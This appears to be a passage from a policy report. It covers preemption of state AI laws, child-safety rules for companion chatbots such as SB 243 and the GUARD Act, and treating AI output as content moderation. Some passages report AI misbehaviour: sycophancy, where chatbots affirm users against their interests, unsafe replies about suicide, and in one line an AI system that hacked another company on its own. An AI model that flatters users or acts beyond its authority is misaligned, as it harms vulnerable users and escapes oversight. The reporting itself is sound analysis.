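Carson did not say whether Section 230's problems came from the statute itself or from how courts read it. Some critics think Congress should never have granted immunity for other people's content. Others blame the 1997 America Online ruling, which abolished the older rule that a distributor could be liable for harmful material it knew about. If the courts stretched a reasonable law, Congress could safely preempt some state AI laws by drafting narrowly, but if the statute itself was the mistake, narrow drafting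 may not be enough.

His claim that the consequences of Section 230 proved "nearly uncorrectable" looks too strong after this year's verdicts and settlements. But on balance those cases support his conclusion, because state law made the correction possible.

### Immunity and preemption are different instruments

Carson also told the committee that the preemption proposals in Congress so far amounted to "a federal immunity toward AI." This combines immunity, which protects a defendant from a claim, with preemption, which may leave the injured person a claim under federal law or surviving state laws. Section 230 does both, since it shields services from most civil claims and bars liability under inconsistent state laws.

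Congress could give AI companies immunity from lawsuits without preempting state law, or preempt state law without giving them immunity. For example, it could protect them from federal lawsuits and leave state law untouched, or it could forbid states to require safety audits while letting people sue for negligence. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 contained a section on preemption but would also have repealed Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A preemption law resembles Section 230 most closely if it blocks lawsuits, sets no federal rules to replace the state ones, and never expires.

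It would be unusual for Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (2025), Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins studied how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food, and found that it typically replaced the state laws it displaced. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there. Airline deregulation, one of their examples, fits the pattern of replacement less well, because in 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation and also barred states from regulating rates, routes and services. But airlines still had a federal safety regulator, and AI companies have no equivalent.

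The history of federal limits on state laws also suggests that if leaving states free to regulate proves to be a mistake, it will be easier to fix than the mistake of limiting them. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced the rule with a weaker national one within a month of its taking effect. Congress has never moved that quickly to return a power over the internet that it had taken from the states.

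### The ten-year moratorium

The 2025 moratorium came closest to Carson's description. For ten years, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions, mostly for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The proposal contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

People disagreed about whether it would also have blocked lawsuits. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper on the committee's website, argued that it would. The text listed civil liability among the requirements states could not impose, unless a general law treated AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions." The paper argued that AI usually replaces a person, not another system, so there would be nothing to compare it with. Its warning that self-driving cars could ignore speed limits is strained,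 because a judge would look hard for a way to avoid that result, but its concern about lawsuits had a firmer basis in the text.

The House version of the ban exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz's version did not, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed both. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns about including the ban in a budget bill, Cruz tied it more closely to federal broadband grants. The think tank thought this probably meant that states that kept their AI laws risked losing funding from the whole $42.5 billion program, not just from the $500 million the bill added.

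Blackburn objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt certain laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Maria Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids" and said it gave AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. The deal collapsed that night. Blackburn sided with Cantwell and told the Senate that states were the ones "protecting children in the virtual space," as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports.

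Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal failed, and he and others kept looking for another way to limit state laws.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed again. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bars that draft from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on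 child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

These exceptions apply only to the draft law. The order does not exempt child-safety laws from the task force or the funding conditions, so a state could not safely rely on the exceptions.

An executive order also cannot repeal a state's law. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection at every stage, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its AI Act, which the Justice Department had challenged in court.

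In its AI framework, published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and create one national standard instead of 50. One online summary, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026*, lists child safety, fraud prevention, zoning and government procurement as the areas left to the states. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the White House also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. A law that limited both state rules and liability would be much more like Section 230 than one that only preempted state rules.

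The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do and to plan for the dangers. That knowledge would be useful to a regulator, but the recommendation does not by itself require anything of developers.

### The House bills and Section 9(b)

The next proposal did include federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people and companies use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties.

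Carson still opposed the draft, telling Roll Call that it turned the current floor under state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In March he had complained that Congress would leave a vacuum, but now he objected that states could not go beyond the federal rules. The second complaint may be right, but the comparison with Section 230 supports the first much better.

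The draft still left a small regulatory vacuum. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, but the office's wording suggests that the training-data law would have disappeared without a federal equivalent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it harmful on balance as written because it preempted so much.

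Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what they disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

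The sponsors aimed it at the same three frontier laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Laws that apply to everyone would survive, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, much as states enforce national food-labeling rules they may not change. It would preempt state laws without giving developers immunity, and Carson's description of earlier proposals does not fit it.

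The bill does not define "new," so a state law that only copied the federal duties might survive. A state might also argue that a law already on its books is not new, although the sponsors plainly want to displace existing laws. Section 9 has no expiry date, unlike the June draft. It also blocks state requirements that the bill does not replace. Only the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety work, but no state could require other developers to hire one.

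On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that switches to floor preemption, so more protective state laws would remain in force. That would answer most of Carson's objection from June. But a state might require faster incident reports and weaker audits, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was "more protective" overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

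### What the states would keep

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it would leave to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI, for ten years | Laws that ease AI's adoption, and general laws that treat AI like comparable systems; criminal laws in the House version |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Similar laws, for five years | Certain exempted laws as well |
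| Executive Order 14365, instructions for a draft law | Laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy | Child safety, data center infrastructure, state procurement and use |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | Child safety, fraud prevention, zoning, procurement |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Use and deployment, including companion chatbots; general laws |
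| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Protection of minors, use and deployment, general laws, procurement |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker laws than the federal one | More protective laws |

Child safety gets special treatment partly because preemption has little chance of passing otherwise. Blackburn's concern for state child-safety laws helped defeat the moratorium, and later sponsors learned from that. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, promised a national standard that would preserve "the ability of states and parents to protect children."

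The exception's legal effect depends on the bill. It could save dozens of laws from a broad moratorium. It does less in the FRONTIER Act, because most rules on how a chatbot treats a teenager are unrelated to catastrophic risk and Section 9(b) would not affect them. It is most likely to matter for incident reporting. The bill's definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," which could include a chatbot that encourages suicide. A state could clearly still require a report if the user was 15, but if the user was 19, as Sam Nelson was when he died, the state would have to argue that another exception applied.

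The pattern also determines which harms states may address. They would keep most of their power over the kinds of harm to children associated with platforms, where regret over social media is strongest. As the preemption narrowed, it focused more on the risks from frontier models' capabilities. That focus is reasonable if strong federal rules take over, since a state has little ability to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If Congress preempted state laws on these risks and the federal rules turned out weak, states could still protect a child from a companion chatbot but could not make its developer disclose how it manages the risk of a biological attack.

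### The industry's case for one standard

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules raise costs, delay products and hurt small firms most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These counts do not show how many of the laws conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins discuss 107 state AI laws from 2024, many of which banned sexual deepfakes, set up study groups or funded research. They found in September 2025 that the feared chaos had not arrived.

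CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more specific example at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026: some laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real difficulty for companies, but age checks mostly protect children, so the child-safety exceptions would leave much of the conflict in place.

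CCIA also produced the best-known estimate in the debate. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The calculation in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) has two parts.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA's own research had found that workers using AI were 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20 percent, which would make productivity 3 percent higher. He then applied that 3 percent gain to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services.

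The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He credited the whole increase to preemption and assumed that the government would collect 17.3 percent of it in tax. But the Penn Wharton figure measures the effect of AI, so crediting all of it to preemption assumes that the economy would gain nothing from AI if state laws remained. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the tax revenue would be about $56 billion. In another CCIA analysis, Wagener put the total benefit at up to $269 billion, less than half the total in this one.

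The case for uniformity does not depend on this estimate. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case is strongest for the development of general-purpose models, because a company builds one model for the whole country and the federal government has more of the relevant expertise. Concern for small businesses is a poor reason to preempt frontier laws in particular, since hardly any small businesses train frontier models.

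Floor preemption would give the industry less of the uniformity it wants. A developer selling one model nationwide would probably follow the strictest state's law everywhere, and a later, stricter law could change its obligations. Companies might still prefer a common minimum to none. Schruers said that he wanted a harmonized national approach and that "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective.

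Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way. But Fiefia's own bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, two of the subjects Section 9(b) covers. He plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, and he doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

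## What happens when child-safety rules for social media are applied to chatbots?

On October 13, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to protect children's mental health. AB 56 requires social media platforms to show mental health warnings to users under 18, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025). SB 243 regulates companion chatbots and includes its own warning that they "may not be suitable for some minors."

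Legislators have carried over much more than warnings:

| Remedy | Social media version | Chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | New York's limits on personalized feeds for minors | New York's 2026 chatbot law; the federal GUARD Act |
| Parental controls | Parental consent for those feeds | Adam's Law, California's 2026 addition to SB 243 |
| Limits on engagement | California's 2026 ban on autoplay and personalized feeds for under-16s | Break reminders in SB 243 |
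| Warnings | AB 56 | SB 243 |
| Action on self-harm | Duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act | Crisis protocols in SB 243 and Adam's Law |
| Outside audits | The original Kids Online Safety Act | Adam's Law |

New York copied its social media rules most directly. Its chatbot law draws on the age-check framework of the state's law on addictive feeds, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

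### California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A system can fit this definition even if its company doesn't market it as a friend, so the law may cover some general-purpose assistants. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, and smart speakers that don't form relationships with their users.

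The main duties are these:

- **All users.** The company must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Users the company knows are minors.** It must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.
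- **Reports.** From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data.
- **Lawsuits.** Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The second group of duties in SB 243 is weakened because it applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. The law does not require companies to find out how old their users are, so a company that never asks may have no more duties to a 14-year-old than to an adult. COPPA created a similar incentive not to ask.

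The reports are also hard to interpret, because a low number of referrals could mean either that few users were in distress or that the chatbot failed to detect their distress. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a California Legislature analysis.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She then wrote Adam's Law (SB 1119) with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243. The state Senate passed an early version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom signed the final version in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are among the bereaved families who have sued chatbot companies and pressed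 legislators to act.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam's Law requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child-safety audits. With this law, California restored the audits within a year of dropping them, which is the kind of correction Collingridge hoped for.

In the same group of bills, Newsom approved a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Legislators kept this product away from children before it became common. They did not borrow that approach from social media, as nobody had done the same with Instagram.

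### The GUARD Act

The main federal bill on companion chatbots is the GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. Blumenthal told the committee that they had learned from social media not to rely on companies to regulate themselves, and that he was "done with 'trust us,'" according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*.

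The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original bill and the committee's narrower version. The original would have required people to open an account and prove their age before using almost any chatbot, and would have required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they were not human. The committee's version requires accounts and age checks only for "AI companions" and the disclosure only at the start of each conversation.

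The law would bar minors from using AI companions, even with a parent's permission. When it took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts and reopen only those of verified adults. They would also have to recheck users' ages periodically. A birth date or a ticked box would not be enough, which would correct COPPA's best-known failure. Companies could accept a government ID, a credit card backed by one, or age information from a phone's operating system or app store.

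Two new crimes would apply to all chatbots. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offense if it made a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct. The same fine would apply if the chatbot solicited, induced or coerced minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. A $250,000 fine is small for a large AI company, but the total would depend on how courts counted offenses.

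The US attorney general would enforce the age checks and the ban, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. Families would get no new right to sue. State laws that are at least as protective would remain in force.

The hardest question is what counts as an AI companion. The bill covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, either by persistently suggesting affection or engaging with the user's "emotional disclosures," or by presenting a lasting character as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. An app that offers a simulated girlfriend clearly qualifies.

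It is less clear whether ChatGPT would count as a companion, because OpenAI sells it as an assistant but teenagers tell it about their feelings. If those conversations make it a companion, OpenAI would have to check every user's age, and the amended bill would be nearly as broad as the original. If they don't, the ban would not cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine family's lawsuit, and only the criminal provisions and disclosure rules would apply. The attorney general could write regulations but could add only requirements that the act expressly authorized, so Congress might have to settle the question itself.

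The bill has been on the Senate calendar since May 11, but no floor vote had been reported by early December. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. There is also a House version. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced an alternative that emphasizes privacy and what Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) calls "parental empowerment."

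### New York and the other states

New York has gone further than California by regulating how a chatbot talks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that it covers many chatbots that nobody designed or marketed as companions. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- claim to be human or to have feelings;
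- suggest that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- flatter the user or present opinions as its own;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- use what the user said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier, or in a previous session.

Other states have been more cautious. Washington requires reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors, but exempts educational tools, according to K-12 Dive. Oregon's 2026 law has a similar exemption. It also lets injured people sue, as California's does, so enforcement does not depend on an attorney general bringing a case.

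In Republican-controlled Utah, a bill took a different approach by requiring the largest developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, the state legislator who spoke at the December panel on preemption. The requirement would not have depended on users proving their age, so a company could not have avoided it by not asking. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Republicans therefore disagree about how to protect children as well as about preemption, since Hawley's bill relies on identity checks and Fiefia's relied on planning by developers.

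Technology companies are trying to influence how safety laws define the chatbots they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that the companies want state rules written to exempt some of their key products. The largest companies would find it easy to support a law that covers companion chatbots but leaves out general-purpose assistants.

### Why a conversation is different from a feed

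A social media feed selects from other people's posts. It can harm a teenager by showing her hundreds of images of thinner girls, by introducing her to a predator or by keeping her awake. A platform can remove a harmful post or stop recommending it, and researchers can check how many people saw it.

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just said. No stranger has to be involved and usually nobody else sees the conversation, so there may be no post for another user to report. If a teenager writes that her friends all hate her, a social media feed might show her sad videos, but a chatbot can tell her she is right.

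This tendency to agree is called sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to resolve it. Participants also rated those replies higher and trusted the sycophantic model more. A company could therefore lose customers by making its chatbot disagree with them, even if it sells no advertising.

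Time limits are poorly suited to chatbots. A reminder after three hours might help a teenager who is losing sleep, but a harmful exchange can take ten minutes, and someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night may never see it. Telling users that they are talking to AI seems most useful for young children. Most teenagers already know this, and they can still become attached.

Parental controls only partly suit chatbots. A parent can limit a child's hours or turn off a feature, but may have to read private conversations to find out whether a chatbot is giving bad advice. A teenager who expects that may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one her parents don't know about. In Australia, the share of parents unaware of their child's recent social media use rose after the ban.

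Age checks make more sense for chatbots than for feeds in one respect, because a company that knows a user is 14 can change every reply instead of relying on removing other people's posts. A ban may also be easier to live with. Teenagers who quit Instagram on their own can lose touch with friends who stay, but they don't need a companion app to keep up with friends. Teenagers could still get around the rules by borrowing accounts or by downloading models and running them themselves.

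Self-harm protocols are the most promising rules to carry over from social media to chatbots, because the company can respond in the middle of the conversation. But referrals alone are a low standard. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, regulators counting referrals under SB 243 would have recorded more than 100 successes. A better protocol would also govern what the chatbot says after a referral, and when it should stop discussing the subject or bring in a person.

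Outside audits also suit chatbots well. Testers can write conversations in the voice of a distressed 13-year-old, run them thousands of times and repeat them after each update. The tests would have to include long conversations, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

New York's ban on flattery, which isn't drawn from social media law, addresses sycophancy most directly. But the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, according to The Indian Express, and some of its other rules might make sycophancy harder to reduce. For example, the rule against chatbots presenting opinions as their own might discourage a chatbot from telling a student "I think this plan is a mistake." The 12-hour limit on memory should make attachment less likely, but read literally, it could also stop a chatbot from taking into account that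 a teenager mentioned suicide the day before.

### What is known about teenagers and chatbots

The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64 percent used AI chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. In results published the following February, 12 percent said they had used one for emotional support or advice.

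Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 teenagers about AI companions specifically. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 72 percent had tried one and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. The two surveys used different questions, and "companion" is a vague word to both teenagers and lawyers. Neither survey can show whether the chatbots did any harm.

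Tests of chatbots' replies come closer to measuring what the laws regulate. Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organization, and his colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the results with clinicians' ratings of each question's risk. ChatGPT and Claude gave no direct answers to the riskiest questions, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between questions of intermediate risk. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 53 percent of 1,200 replies harmful.

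The second figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful reply, because the researchers wrote the prompts to look for failures. Both tests used models that companies have since replaced. The tests still show that safeguards can fail and that outsiders can measure the failures, which is a good argument for repeated audits.

Trials are the rarest kind of evidence on chatbot use. In one of the larger ones, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

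Neither that trial nor Cheng's experiments included teenagers. Social media researchers have followed tens of thousands of pupils for years, though their findings are disputed. No comparable research exists for companion chatbots, and if a study began today, the product might be obsolete by the time it finished.

Senators heard from four expert witnesses on this question at Maria Cantwell's hearing in January 2026: Twenge, Radesky, Jared Cooney Horvath, who directs an education company, and Emily Cherkin, a screen-time consultant. All four said Congress should act as soon as possible, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's account.

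Radesky argued that children learn who they are and what a healthy relationship feels like by attaching to other people, and that AI companions exploit their need for attachment. Twenge said she worried more about companion apps than about social media, and asked how children whose first relationships were with sycophantic chatbots would manage with real people. She also said there was less research on AI because it was so new.

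That admission should limit how much weight the testimony carries. Radesky's account of how the harm might happen is plausible, but the comparison with social media was a forecast. None of the prominent skeptics about social media's effects testified, and the published account comes from the office of a senator who was arguing for regulation. The testimony is stronger support for low-burden precautions that legislators can revise than for a permanent ban.

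### Privacy, speech and access to help

The privacy objection applies most strongly to age checks. EFF warned that the original GUARD Act could force countless companies to collect sensitive identity data. The amended bill partly addresses this concern by covering fewer chatbots. It would also limit companies to the data they need, require them to encrypt it, forbid them to sell or share it, and make them delete it once they no longer need it.

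Those protections cover the age data but not the conversations. Adults who want to use a companion would still have to prove their age repeatedly and give up some anonymity, and what people tell a companion is often more intimate than anything they would post. The bill allows companies to accept a simple confirmation of adulthood from a phone's operating system, which would reduce the danger because a breach would expose less data if the company held no copies of IDs.

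EFF also says the narrower bill still creates serious problems for online speech. Supporters can point to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision supports age checks for sexual chatbots, but it offers much less support for requiring them on a companion that discusses homework and loneliness. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only a correlation with harm. Thin scientific evidence that chatbots harm minors could therefore also make restrictions on them harder to defend in court.

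Rules against deception seem easier to defend than New York's bans on opinions and flattery. A state has an obvious interest in stopping a product from telling a child that it is human. The bans restrict a much wider range of speech, and companies may struggle to know what they forbid. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* reports that the trade group Tech:NYC has already criticized the law's "vague language."

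A related complaint is that rules meant for children end up covering adults. In April, CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) pointed out that parts of the children's bill, as then written, applied to "users," a word it did not define. That breadth is sometimes justified. Adults can be suicidal too, and SB 243's crisis protocol deliberately covers everyone. The complaint is more persuasive about rules that treat an adult's choice of companion chatbot like a child's.

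Opponents also fear that minors will lose access to useful chatbots. Tech:NYC says children need tools that help them learn and prepare for careers. The amended GUARD Act would still let minors use chatbots that are not companions, and the exemptions in Washington and Oregon address much of the concern about schoolwork.

None of this helps a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Supporters of a ban can reply, as Radesky worries, that brief relief might make it harder to form friendships. No long trial has tested this in teenagers.

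EFF's related objection that the GUARD Act leaves parents no choice is partly right. Parental consent has worked poorly under COPPA, but a father who has tried an app with his 17-year-old may know more about its effect on her than Congress does. For older teenagers, Adam's Law looks like the better first attempt, because it lets them keep using chatbots while auditors find out what the chatbots do.

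## Can AI output be governed as content moderation?

New York's chatbot law limits what companies' chatbots may say to children. Some scholars would treat all AI output this way, as a new case of the content moderation problem that platforms have worked on for two decades. Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford University, makes the fullest case for this approach in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024). She uses "content moderation" broadly, to include both the choices companies make about what a model generates or a platform shows and the laws that limit those choices.

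### Appel's comparison

Appel adapted a list of features that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1996 to describe face-to-face conversation, and added some of her own. Her table compares AI chatbots with platforms on 21 features, and they match on 12. Both record what users do, learn their preferences, handle any subject and make decisions that outsiders can't easily explain. Both also moderate content, the match her argument depends on most.

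They differ on the other nine. Appel was writing about chatbots, before AI agents were common, and agents have since changed several of these rows:

| Feature | Chatbots, 2024 | Social media | What agents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the user itself | Yes | No | Little |
| Connects users with each other | No | Yes | Agents can email people or post in public |
| Works through dialogue | Yes | No | Agents can work for hours between messages |
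| Usually gives one output at a time | Yes | No | One request can lead to hundreds of files and actions |
| Serves content endlessly | No | Yes | Little |
| Serves many purposes | Yes | No | Agents serve even more |
| Hides most of its moderation | Yes | No | Little |
| Moderates before the user receives content | Yes | No | An action can take effect before anyone reviews it |
| Lets the user send and receive at once | No | Yes | Users can add instructions while an agent works |

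Some of these changes make AI more like a platform, but they don't make content moderation a better model for regulating it. An AI agent can do harm without publishing anything, for example by deleting a company's files.

Appel concludes that most of the differences are of degree, not kind. The number of shared features only weakly supports this, because several of them, such as hiding technical detail behind a simple screen, also apply to online banking. The difference that matters most under Section 230 is that a chatbot composes its own words.

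Her recommendations hold up better than the comparison. She wants AI companies to do four things:

- counter political and other bias, through transparency, access for outside researchers, independent oversight and more choice for users;
- hire staff to work on problems such as young people's well-being and election integrity;
- pay for social science research on how people use their products;
- develop expertise outside the United States.

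Social media's history best supports giving researchers access, since Meta ran an experiment on quitting Facebook and kept it from the public for five years. Appel adds that researchers need legal protection when they test a company's product without its permission. User choice is less promising. She points to Mastodon, a social network whose communities run their own servers and set their own rules. A similar arrangement might calm arguments about a chatbot's politics, but it would do nothing about sexual deepfakes, because anyone who wants one would choose the most permissive setting.

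Appel, who discloses that she worked on two research projects with Meta, also contrasts social media companies, which attend to current risks, with AI companies, which worry more about "extreme risks in the more distant future." Her paper lends some support to the charge that comparing AI with social media gives more weight to the kinds of harm platforms cause. An AI system has since hacked another company by itself, so such risks were less distant than her description implies.

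### Moderation before and after publication

On a platform, moderation mostly begins after somebody posts, though some software blocks known images of child abuse during upload. Software or another user flags a post, and the company decides whether to remove it, label it or show it to fewer people. The author can often see what happened and appeal.

An AI developer controls output mostly before the model produces it. It selects the training data, then uses examples and ratings to train the model to decline some requests and answer others carefully. The developer may also add filters that check each request and each finished answer, so the user sees only what passes.

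This gives developers a power that platforms lack, because one change to a model can prevent the same harm for every user at once. It also makes mistakes harder to notice. People know what they wrote when a platform removes their post, but someone who asks a chatbot about abortion and gets a slanted or incomplete answer may not realize that anything is missing. Appel points out that a model can avoid a subject without saying so. European law requires platforms to report what they remove and why. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be having outsiders repeatedly ask it the same questions and publish the answers.

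In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) try to extend social media platforms' protections to AI. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its hardest moderation decisions. They want users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They also want companies to prevent chatbots from regenerating removed material.

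The last request is difficult to meet because a developer has to recognize a picture that does not exist yet, whereas a platform can make a digital fingerprint of an existing picture and block exact copies.

Carozza and Nossel call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin." They count just over three pages of policy for Meta's AI, compared with roughly 80 for its platforms, and little more than 1,000 words for OpenAI. This is unfair to OpenAI, which has also published the Model Spec, a much longer document on how its models should behave. A stronger criticism is that users have few ways to challenge a developer that breaks its own rules.

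### One sexual deepfake, from request to removal

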